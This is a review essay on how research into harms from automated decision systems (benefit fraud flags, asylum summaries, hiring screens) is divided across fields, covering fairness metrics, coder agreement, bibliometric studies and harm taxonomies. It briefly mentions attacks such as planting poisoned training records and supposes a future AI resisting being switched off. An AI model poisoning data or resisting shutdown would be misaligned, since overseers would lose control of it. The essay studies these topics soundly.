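# Research on preventing harm from automated decision systems: how it is divided, what it neglects, and the case for a shared classification

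## What automated decision systems are and how their harms are described

An automated decision system makes decisions about people, wholly or partly by machine. It includes a model or set of rules, along with the data, software, staff and procedures involved in producing the decision. Welfare offices use such systems to flag suspicious claims, lenders to set credit limits, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject. The system's user is often someone else, such as a caseworker or recruiter, and the decision subject may never learn that a machine was involved.

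Computer scientists, lawyers, engineers and scholars of public administration all study how automated decision systems harm people and how to prevent it. They describe the same event in different words and tend to test different remedies. To find research on wrongly stopped benefits, a reader has to look under "false positives" in one literature, "due process" in another and "hazards" in a third. A common classification might help, but it would need terms that mean the same thing to everyone who uses it.

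The term "automated decision system" can be defined broadly or narrowly. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, take their definition from *Automating Society 2019* (2019), a survey of automated decisions in Europe by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch. That definition covers a decision-making model, an algorithm that turns the model into code, the data the code uses, and the whole environment in which people use the system. The original wording specifies the political and economic environment, so it includes the decision to adopt a system at all. When AlgorithmWatch examined SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, it asked whether the data were biased and also whether the government wanted the system because austerity had left it with too few caseworkers. The second question matters, but a definition that includes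 the whole economy sets no limit on what counts as part of the system. A workable definition would cover the model, data, software, staff and procedures.

AlgorithmWatch also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because simple rule-based scoring, which few people would call AI, can still have a major effect on someone's life. Mökander and colleagues introduce automated decision systems as "autonomous self-learning systems", which would exclude a fixed rule in a spreadsheet. A definition that includes such rules is more useful, because a claimant who loses her benefit to one is no better off than if a neural network had made the decision.

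### Decisions and advice

Some systems act alone, while others advise an official who has the final say. Mökander and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, describes employers whose AI agents score and reject résumés before a person reads them. Those rejections are fully automated, even if a manager later interviews the remaining applicants. Michigan's food-aid agency uses AI in a more advisory role. Its spokesperson said that AI tools flag discrepancies in case files and that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

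An official who is formally responsible for a decision may have little practical ability to question it. Arkansas used an algorithm to determine home-care benefits under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Officials who don't know how a figure was calculated have little basis for departing from it.

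Public offices use language models, the technology behind chatbots, largely to read and draft documents. The fullest current account, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), reports that the British interior ministry uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in every asylum decision. One summarises interview transcripts and the other searches country policy. The campaigners object that a summary can omit or reframe the facts a claim depends on. The responsible minister, Norris (2026), replied to such concerns in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence themselves.

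The ministry's own trial does not rule out that worry. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and did not appear to affect the quality of decisions. But specialists had first read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the finding applies to summaries that had passed a check. According to Open Rights Group, experts checked 0.3% of summaries in live use between April and July 2026. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but its figure is based on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information responses.

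A trial in Colorado shows that such a tool can look better than it is. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, gave staff who decide unemployment claims a language model that drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers. The staff rated it highly, and its questions were better than those in the historical files. But in the randomised comparison, staff who used it showed no improvement in quality or speed over colleagues who worked without it.

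### A benefit office as an example

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a benefit office screens 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Payment stops as soon as the system flags a claim.

| | Flagged, payment stops | Not flagged, payment continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
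| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Three in four of the flagged claims are honest. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so flagging a small share of the honest claims produces more flags than catching a large share of the fraudulent ones. The office could truthfully announce that its system classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, although a system that flagged no claims would classify 98% correctly.

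*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines *harm* as the adverse lived experiences that result from a system's deployment and operation. Here the word covers adverse effects on a person, a group or society. The 4,900 honest claimants suffer *allocative harm*, one of the paper's five types, which is the loss of money, goods or opportunity because of a decision. If others hear of it and stop claiming what they are entitled to, or lose faith in the office, the damage reaches institutions and becomes *social system harm*.

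A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from safety engineering and explains how to recognise a hazard. An engineer picks an attribute of the system, measures it, and compares the result with a criterion, the limit of what is acceptable. Here the attribute could be how the system treats honest claims, measured by the share it flags, and the criterion could be 1%. If the system flags 5%, it is in a hazardous state as soon as the office switches it on, before any payment stops. There can also be a second hazard that the overall rate doesn't show. If a fifth of the honest claimants are migrants, and the system flags 13% of them but only 3% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 5%, but migrants make up more than half of the people wrongly cut off.

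The *harm mechanism* is the chain of causes by which the system harms someone. For example, suppose a claimant enters her income before tax on one form and after tax on another. A matching program flags the difference as concealment, her score crosses the threshold, the payment rule cuts her off, the letter goes to an old address, and she misses her rent. No single step would have been enough to cause the harm. If a caseworker had compared the two forms before payment stopped, the same false flag would have delayed her payment at most.

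*Mitigation* is possible at each link, and means any action that makes harm less likely or less severe, including action after the event. The office could repair the matching program, raise the threshold or have a caseworker review each flag before payments stop. Once the harm has happened, the office can still offer *redress*, which means correcting the decision, restoring the person's position or paying compensation. This claimant might receive her missing payments and the cost of the late fee on her rent.

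*Recourse* is a change that the decision subject can make to get a better decision next time, such as entering the after-tax figure on both forms. *Contestability* is the subject's ability to challenge a past decision as wrong and have it changed. Recourse suits a loan applicant whom the bank has correctly judged to be short of savings. For an honest claimant, however, recourse would mean adapting to the office's mistake, and it would not return the money she lost. Contestability addresses the mistake, but an appeal that only restarts her payments from today is not full redress.

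An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI or automated system led to harm; some databases also include near misses. An event counts only if someone records it, so the 4,900 stopped payments could appear in a database as a single incident after a newspaper story, or not appear at all.

### The communities that study such a case

At least six research communities could study the benefit office, and they would start with different questions. Specialists in machine-learning fairness, a branch of computer science, would ask whether the errors fall equally on different groups. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) sort the field's definitions of fairness into those that treat similar individuals alike and those that match some statistic across groups. Fairness specialists would describe flag rates of 13% and 3% as bias or unequal error rates, and would retrain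 the model or move its thresholds until the rates matched. That would end a real injustice, but with both groups at 5%, the office would still stop 4,900 honest payments.

Lawyers share part of that concern, since US law recognises "disparate impact", the harm that a neutral-looking policy does to a protected group. They also use fairness to mean due process, which, as Mulligan and colleagues summarise it, requires that people can see the data and logic behind a decision and can correct or challenge it. On this view, the office took money without a hearing, and the first remedy is to give people notice, reasons and an appeal, preferably before payment stops. Scholars of public administration, who often work alongside lawyers, would call the harm wrongful denial and ask how the office performed before it had the software. That question is reasonable, since Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate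 that 44% of US food-aid denials are incorrect. An obvious first step would be to audit a random sample of decisions regularly, whether people or software made them.

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use and experience technology. Its researchers would watch caseworkers at their screens and talk to claimants. They might find that staff trust a flag too readily and that claimants don't understand a letter, and would redesign the flag and the letter with the people who have to use them.

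System safety engineers start from the premise that safety is, in the words of Rismani and colleagues, "an *emergent* property" of interacting technical, human and organisational parts. In the benefit office, every part may work as specified and harm still follows, because a flag stops payment directly and nobody learns which flags were wrong. Engineers would call this a missing control, and would add a check before payment stops and a monitor that suspends the system when too many appeals succeed. Mökander and colleagues cite the term "the fallacy of the broken part" for the opposite habit of looking for a faulty component to fix when the fault lies in what someone asked the system to do.

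Privacy and security researchers would worry about attackers. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) lists the main routes of attack. An attacker can find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, craft an input that evades the model, or plant false records for the model to learn from. The field's standard tool against leaks is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that no single record changes the result by much. As Bosri and colleagues point out, the noise can reduce accuracy more for minority groups than for others. One research community's remedy may therefore widen a gap that another is trying to close.

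AI safety researchers mostly study the risk that advanced AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. If the office had trained its model on past accusations, they would say the model had learned to predict whom investigators accuse rather than who commits fraud. They would call this a misspecified objective, and would want thorough tests before deployment and a reliable way to switch the system off.

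Studies of papers and co-authors can measure how separate these communities are, but the confusion between their vocabularies is plain without such studies. Mulligan and colleagues trace part of the bitter dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness.

### Scoping reviews and agreement between coders

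Much of the evidence about what researchers study and neglect comes from scoping reviews, which map a body of literature, clarify its concepts or find its gaps (Munn, Peters and colleagues, 2018, *Systematic review or scoping review?*). A systematic review, by contrast, typically gathers every study on a narrow question, such as whether a treatment works.

Shelby and colleagues followed the usual five stages. They set their research questions, then searched a large index of computing papers for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm". This produced 85 articles after they removed duplicates. They found another 125 items by checking the references in those articles and searching other organisations' publications. They then dropped 38 items that did not meet the selection criteria or had no full text, leaving 172. Two researchers recorded which harms each item described and how it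 defined them. Finally, the team grouped the results into a *taxonomy*, a set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them.

Such a review is a good way to find out which ideas exist in a literature, but its counts need careful interpretation because they depend on where and how the reviewers searched. Shelby and colleagues included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" among their search phrases because those terms already dominated the machine-learning literature. A high count for either type in the 172 items would therefore partly reflect the search. The team also stopped searching when new papers yielded no new kinds of harm. That is a sensible way to complete a list, but it makes the counts a poor estimate of how often each kind comes up.

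Any taxonomy raises a further question: would two people put the same case in the same category? The raw percentage of agreement flatters them, because two coders who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. Kappa is thus the proportion of agreement left "*after* chance agreement is removed from consideration", as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* puts it. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

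Suppose two coders sort 100 complaints about the benefit office into "caused by the system" and "other cause", and agree on 80. If each coder puts half the complaints in each category, the probability that they agree on a complaint by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for the two coin-tossers in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

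The result changes when one category is rare. If each coder attributes only 10 of the 100 complaints to the system, and they never choose the same one, they still agree on 80 complaints, all labelled "other cause". Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. A taxonomy of harms is likely to have many rare categories, so percentage agreement alone is weak evidence of whether it works. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders are consistent, because two people who misread a category in the same way will score 1.

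## Studies of papers and co-authors: how separate the research communities are

If the communities that could study the benefit office rarely write together or read one another's work, their publications should show it. Two recent studies have used publications to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which covers bias, accountability and other harms that AI systems already cause. Most research on automated decisions about people belongs to AI ethics. Neither study includes much law, public administration or medicine, so they measure only one of several gaps between research communities, and the other gaps may matter more to a claimant whose payments have stopped.

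### Co-authors in AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, then used a language model to discard any whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

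To check the language model, two annotators judged 120 of its decisions. The paper reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is the raw share of cases on which they agreed (111 of 120), so the true kappa must be lower. The filter probably still works well enough.

The labels are rougher because they depend on word choice. Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that come from the safety list, so 1 is pure safety, 0 is pure ethics and anything between is mixed. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on how to explain a refused loan could be scored as either, depending on which word its authors prefer. An author's score combines the scores of all their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% are pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

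The main result concerns *homophily*, the tendency of people to form links with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that join two members of the same group, and Roytburg and Miller put it at 83.1%. Some links would fall within a group even if researchers picked co-authors at random, so the figure needs a baseline. Under random mixing, the probability that both ends of a link belong to a particular group is the square of that group's share, and the baseline is the sum of the squares. If mixed authors count as a third group, it is

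0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51² ≈ 0.38

Leaving the mixed authors out raises the safety share to 55% and the ethics share to 45%, and the baseline becomes

0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51

So 83.1% is either more than twice the chance level or about 1.6 times it, depending on how the study treats half of its authors. The paper does not explain this, but its other figures give a clue. Among links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with other safety researchers; the figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%. It seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both. The reason is that a link between the groups counts against safety and again against ethics, but only once in the overall total. For every 100 links between the groups, the percentages imply these numbers:

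| | Links within a group | Links between groups | Share within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 277 | 100 | 73.5% |
| Ethics researchers | 214 | 100 | 68.2% |
| All links | 491 | 100 | 83.1% |

Roytburg and Miller also recalculated homophily after removing the best-connected authors, 100 at a time. Each time, the same sum reproduces their overall figure to within rounding, so their calculation almost certainly used two groups.

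Yet the study can't have dropped the mixed authors, because homophily would then have been 100%. A pure safety author has no papers that match an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none that match a safety keyword, so a paper they wrote together would match neither and would not be in the collection. Most likely, the study assigned each mixed author to the nearer side. In that case the homophily expected by chance is still about 51%, since the table implies that safety researchers hold 55% of all link ends. Correcting the measured 83.1% for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, gives (0.831 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.66. That is strong clustering, though many people in each cluster also publish on the other field's topics.

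Some of the clustering also comes from the method. A paper's label counts toward the score of each co-author, so two people who have published only two papers, both together, will have identical scores. Roytburg and Miller compare their network with versions in which they shuffle the labels among authors, which removes this built-in similarity. The real network would therefore look more clustered than the shuffled ones even if nobody preferred to work with people in their own field. A fairer test would label people by something other than their joint papers, such as their department or earlier work.

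The study's other well-known claim, from its abstract, is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results, however, are about authors. The 5% with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people writing with a great many others, and hardly any from the division between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because the top 1% of authors carry 58% of the chains and that share falls to zero once the 100 best-connected people are removed. But the same removal also brings the share to zero when the labels are shuffled.

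The gap between safety and ethics looks smaller when measured by the distance between researchers. Five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics. For work on automated decisions, the scattering within ethics may matter at least as much as the distance to safety.

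### Whether papers discuss the other field

Researchers can read each other's work without writing together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. For ethics, they collected every paper from the two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), since both began in 2018. Safety has no such conference, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers. The total is 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields.

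A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on *engagement* and *integration*. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the two fields. Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores. The last column of the table summarises what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see as the advantages and drawbacks of each mode.

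| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | Researchers get on with concrete work, but leave real disagreements unexamined |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Groups can form broad coalitions, but problems on the boundary slip past them |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Fields can solve shared problems, but a forced synthesis may dilute separate lines of inquiry |
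| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Critics bring assumptions into the open, but may descend to personal attacks |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers whose full text was available. To check the model's scores, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. Their agreement with the model was moderate at best, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The earlier figures are the better guide to reliability because the researchers had not yet seen the model's reasons. Even if the true number of papers in the rare modes were twice as high, more than 90% of papers would still be disengaged. Comparisons among the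 rare modes are much less reliable, because each contains only 32 to 72 papers.

The 95.4% figure is harder to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but a low score only shows that a paper didn't address them. A paper on lending thresholds has no particular reason to discuss whether a future AI system might resist being switched off. Disengagement also includes passing mentions, and a quarter of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field at least once. Unlike homophily, the figure has no baseline for comparison. Nobody knows, for example, what share of papers in two neighbouring medical specialties would pass the same test.

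When ethics papers engage with safety research, they are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's framing (1.48% versus 0.34%). Some argue, for example, that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that current systems often lack.

The two fields nonetheless study many of the same problems, including unexplained model outputs, misleading benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented data and malicious use. Both also study *distribution shift*, in which the cases a system handles in use differ from those in its training data. But they differ in emphasis. If a new rent law changed what honest claims look like, a safety researcher would ask how much accuracy the benefit office's model had lost, and an ethics researcher would ask which claimants bore the extra errors. When they study explanations, ethics researchers worry about a refused applicant who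 gets a reason she can't act on, while safety researchers more often try to understand how the model works internally so that they can monitor and control it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concern about a lack of recourse from automated decisions almost only on the ethics side, along with algorithmic management at work and methods for involving affected people in design. They based this on word frequencies and on categories that one of them assigned from titles and abstracts, with no independent check. The result is still plausible, because much safety research studies how a model behaves in a test environment or in conversation with its user, where there is often no decision subject who could need recourse.

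### Divisions within research on automated decisions

Most of the benefit office's problems fall within what these two studies treat as a single field. Reviews of research on biased systems examine that field more closely, but they measure less exactly how separate the research communities are.

In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems*, Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues reviewed more than 245 articles from 2008 to 2021 across machine learning, human-computer interaction, information retrieval (the study of search) and recommender systems. They describe the early work as "largely disjoint". In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers tried to interpret their models. In the 2000s, data-mining researchers looked for discrimination in historical records, while search researchers studied bias in their training data. All three groups took the developer's point of view.

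By the time of the review, the four areas had come to use the same three steps: detecting bias, managing fairness and explaining the system. The areas differ in who carries out these steps. In machine learning, developers build fairness into the data, the training or the output. In human-computer interaction, outside observers study the system's behaviour and users report whether they find it fair. These two approaches can give different answers. Orphanou and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect outweighed that of being told the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. A benefit office that surveyed only claimants whose payments continued might therefore wrongly conclude that its system was fair.

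Orphanou and colleagues often found it hard to assign an article to one area, since researchers on recommender systems also publish at conferences on human-computer interaction. This suggests that these four communities overlap. The separation may be sharper between computing as a whole and other fields. Orphanou and colleagues did not search law or social science, and they note that the articles they read seldom discussed accountability.

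Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, report a clearer split. They reviewed 100 papers from 2018 to 2024 that propose ways to reduce bias, 72 of them algorithmic. Half the papers came from machine-learning conferences and half from conferences on human-computer interaction. Among papers that aim at *robustness*, meaning steady performance on new data and across populations, 73% appeared at machine-learning conferences. Among those that aim at fairness, 60% appeared at human-computer interaction conferences, not far above the 50% that an even spread would give. The fairness figure also depends on how FAccT is classified. Hashky and Ragan count it under human-computer interaction, where it supplies 32 of the 50 papers, but 62% of those FAccT papers propose algorithms. Counting FAccT as a machine-learning conference would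 put most of the fairness papers in that group too.

FAccT was meant to bring disciplines together, and some of its own members have examined how well it does so. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) coded its papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that 61.3% were broadly technical or scientific, 29.7% came from the humanities, social sciences and arts, and 9.9% were legal. Fairness was a topic in 69%, mostly meaning unequal outcomes between groups. Few papers examined whether procedures were fair, such as whether a claimant gets a hearing before her payments stop. Work on accountability concentrated on technical audits and industry standards, and rarely covered regulation or how to enforce it. Legal and social research did grow over the period.

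The disciplines also use the word "fairness" differently. Mulligan and colleagues cover its meanings in law (due process), machine learning (statistical tests), philosophy and social science. The table applies one test from each field to the benefit office.

| Discipline | One test of fairness | A failure in the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | Would people accept the rule if they didn't know their own place in society? | Few would accept instant suspension if they might be the honest claimant |
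| Law | Could the person see the evidence and answer it? | Payment stops before anyone hears her |
| Social science | Does the system build on existing disadvantage? | Migrants have patchier records, which the matching program treats as suspicious |
| Machine learning | Is a chosen statistic equal across groups? | The system flags 13% of honest migrants and 3% of other honest claimants |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. Mulligan and colleagues describe a system that accepts 80% of men on their merits and 80% of women by lottery. Its equal acceptance rates satisfy the criterion known as demographic parity, but few people would call it fair. Social scientists object more fundamentally to treating race as an attribute that an analyst can delete or control for, because racism also shapes which data exist and how officials classify people.

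Even within machine learning, the criteria conflict. Suppose the benefit office handles 10,000 claims from each of two districts, and fraud is twice as common in the second. The system treats both districts alike, catching 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones:

| | Fraudulent claims | Fraudulent and flagged | Honest but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
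| District A | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| District B | 400 | 320 | 480 | 40% |

The error rates are equal, yet a flag in District A is much less likely to be correct. If the office adjusted the system until flags were equally reliable in both districts, the error rates would have to differ. Error rates and reliability could both be equal only if the system made no mistakes or the districts had the same rate of fraud. Two teams could therefore both calculate correctly, and one could call the system fair while the other called it unfair.

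Mulligan and colleagues offer questions for comparing definitions, and do not want to merge the disciplines or settle on one definition. The questions include what theory each definition is based on, whom it protects and what it counts as a violation. Answering them would show the two teams that they disagree about which errors matter, a disagreement they cannot resolve by collecting more data.

### Whether separation makes research worse

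Both bibliometric studies recommend closer ties between the communities, through joint conference tracks, shared benchmarks or work on common problems. This advice assumes that separate communities prevent less harm than connected ones would. Neither study tests that assumption, because neither measures whether mitigations work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in separate fields may duplicate work by rediscovering ideas that another field already has. Both fields, for instance, now use *counterfactual explanations*, which tell someone what would have had to differ for the decision to change, but one field may have borrowed the method from the other. To show duplication, someone would have to find an idea that one field published and another later reinvented without citing it. The early work that Orphanou and colleagues call disjoint doesn't show duplication either, because interpreting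 models, finding discrimination in old records and correcting search data are different jobs, and it may have been sensible for different people to do them.

The other worry is that neither field notices some problems. Safety research lacks work on recourse, but ethics researchers study it, so this gap does not harm refused applicants. The separation does harm when a problem needs knowledge from both fields, as may be true of the British asylum tool that summarises interviews. An applicant can challenge an omission only if somebody keeps the summary and can compare it with the transcript. Designing that safeguard takes people who know how language models leave things out and people who know how appeals work.

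Interference between remedies is better documented. Adding noise to protect privacy can reduce accuracy for minority groups, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a similar finding for language models, where methods that reduce toxic text have made models more biased against marginalised groups. A team that measures only its own target will miss such effects, and the few papers that connect safety and ethics are unlikely to reveal them. These 59 bridging papers mostly discuss values and governance, and none deals with robustness to attacks, a topic that about a fifth of disengaged papers address. Almost no technical work connects the two fields.

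Dividing the work between communities also has advantages. An engineer who improves a fraud model's accuracy on new data helps honest claimants without needing to read political philosophy. Separate groups can also check each other because their assumptions differ, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves count this diversity as a reason not to merge. Closer contact would not fill a gap that both sides share. Hashky and Ragan reviewed 50 papers from machine learning and 50 from human-computer interaction. Only two of the 100 tested a remedy in real use with the people involved, so such tests were rare in both fields.

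FAccT is the nearest thing to a trial of closer contact between the communities, and its members gave it mixed ratings. In a survey by Laufer and colleagues, they gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but 3.11 for how reviewers from different backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review. One respondent complained of people who read a handful of papers outside their own area and then think they can contribute to it. A common suggestion was to separate the tracks and reviewers by expertise again. Only 60 of the 918 people invited took part, so the responses may not represent the membership.

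## Literature reviews that classify harms

Several teams have tried to combine the research communities' separate lists of harms into a taxonomy. Some started from research papers, others from writing on discrimination, earlier taxonomies or reports of real incidents. They also sorted harms by different features, such as the kind of loss, its legal status or its cause, so the same refused benefit claim can fall into quite different categories in different taxonomies.

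### Where the categories come from

Shelby and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that computing researchers would recognise, so when descriptions of harm in their 172 sources overlapped, they grouped them under the most-cited term that could cover them all. They kept representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm, which were already standard terms in machine learning. They developed the other two types, interpersonal and social system harm, as they grouped the remaining descriptions. The table shows how many distinct descriptions, or codes, they merged into each type.

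| Harm type | What happens | Codes | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group | 14 | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to self-identify; treating social categories as natural facts |
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources unevenly | 11 | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
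| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | 10 | Alienation; increased labour; service or benefit loss |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | 66 | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
| Social system | Systems damage society or increase inequality | 68 | Information, cultural, political and civic, socio-economic, and environmental harms |

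A code may come from one paper or fifty, so these figures measure the variety of harms, not their frequency. Interpersonal and social system harms account for 134 of the 169 codes, so the top-level label is more informative for some harms than for others. "Allocative" nearly always means that someone lost money or an opportunity, whereas "interpersonal" covers both a man who controls his former partner's car through an app and a claimant who has no way to contest a decision.

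The types also overlap, and about 80% of the articles described more than one kind of harm. For example, if speech-recognition software misunderstands an applicant in a video interview, she gets worse service and may also miss out on the job.

None of the five types shows whether a harm is illegal, which is often the first thing a regulator needs to know. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unfairness By Algorithm* (2017), a pair of charts from a US think tank, first sorts harms into loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment and loss of liberty. It then separates harms to individuals from harms to groups, and illegal harms from those that are merely unfair.

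The Future of Privacy Forum used these distinctions to match harms with mitigations. It also asked whether each lawful harm has an illegal counterpart. In many countries, for example, an office may not refuse claims because of the claimants' race, but it may be allowed to refuse more claims from one postcode, even if the effect is much the same. The think tank's charts put illegal individual harms in one group and divide the rest into four, according to whether the harm is individual or collective and whether it has an illegal counterpart. It cautioned that lawful harms may not be ready for legal remedies while people still disagree about whether they are unfair.

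Sorting by legal status helps a claimant's adviser choose between a lawsuit and a campaign to change the rules. But a court ruling can move a refusal from one category to another even though nothing has changed for the claimant. The Future of Privacy Forum also drew mainly on writing about algorithmic discrimination, which is likely to pay less attention to errors that affect every group equally. Its 2025 update, *Potential Harms And Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI*, added literature on AI risk management and has separate tables for harms, for risks that generative AI makes worse, and for mitigation practices.

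*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection, with 1,725 risks extracted from 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. Each category or subcategory in a document counts as a risk, so a danger that 30 documents list can appear 30 times. To classify the entries, the team adjusted two existing schemes until the entries fit.

One of the resulting taxonomies sorts risks by cause: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The other has seven domains, such as privacy and security or misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. Of the entries that the team could classify by cause, 42% describe risks caused by AI systems and 38% describe risks caused by people. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training to address the risks caused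 by people and technical standards to address those caused by AI. That reads too much into the figures, which show how often documents list a risk, not how often people or machines cause harm.

The repository also covers less than its size suggests. Its compilers left out documents about a single sector or a single category of risk, and gave work on types of unfair decision-making as an example of the latter. They searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", so a paper that mentions only "algorithms" or "automated decisions" could be included only through a citation or an expert's suggestion. Much of the detailed research on welfare, credit and hiring decisions would fail one of these tests.

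*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy designed for AIAAIC, a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI, algorithms and automation. More than 25 volunteers joined the working group through an open call. The group drafted categories from earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, consulted experts, and then tried the categories on real cases. The taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms with plain definitions. Annotators can assign several harms to one incident and mark each as actual or potential.

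The group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in nine rounds of testing. After each round, they looked for disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but works with more than two coders. This process was a sensible way to find unclear wording but a weak test of the finished taxonomy, because the annotators had helped to write the definitions. There were also fewer incidents than specific harms, so some categories may hardly have come up. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group has tested the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues also have not tested whether outsiders can apply their categories consistently.

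### One refusal under four taxonomies

Suppose a woman whose condition varies from day to day applies for a disability benefit. The form asks what she can do on a typical day, and a model wrongly scores her as fit for work based on her answer. The model makes this mistake more often for people with variable conditions than for other applicants. A caseworker follows the score, and the refusal letter gives no reason. She goes three months without the payment, and her health gets worse.

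| Part of the event | Shelby and colleagues | Future of Privacy Forum, 2017 | Slattery and colleagues | Abercrombie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loses money she was entitled to | Allocative: opportunity loss or economic loss | Loss of opportunity or economic loss | No category for the loss itself | Human rights: benefits or entitlements loss. Financial: financial or earnings loss |
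| The model errs more often for people like her | Quality-of-service | Illegal or merely unfair, depending on the law | Unequal performance across groups | Human rights: discrimination |
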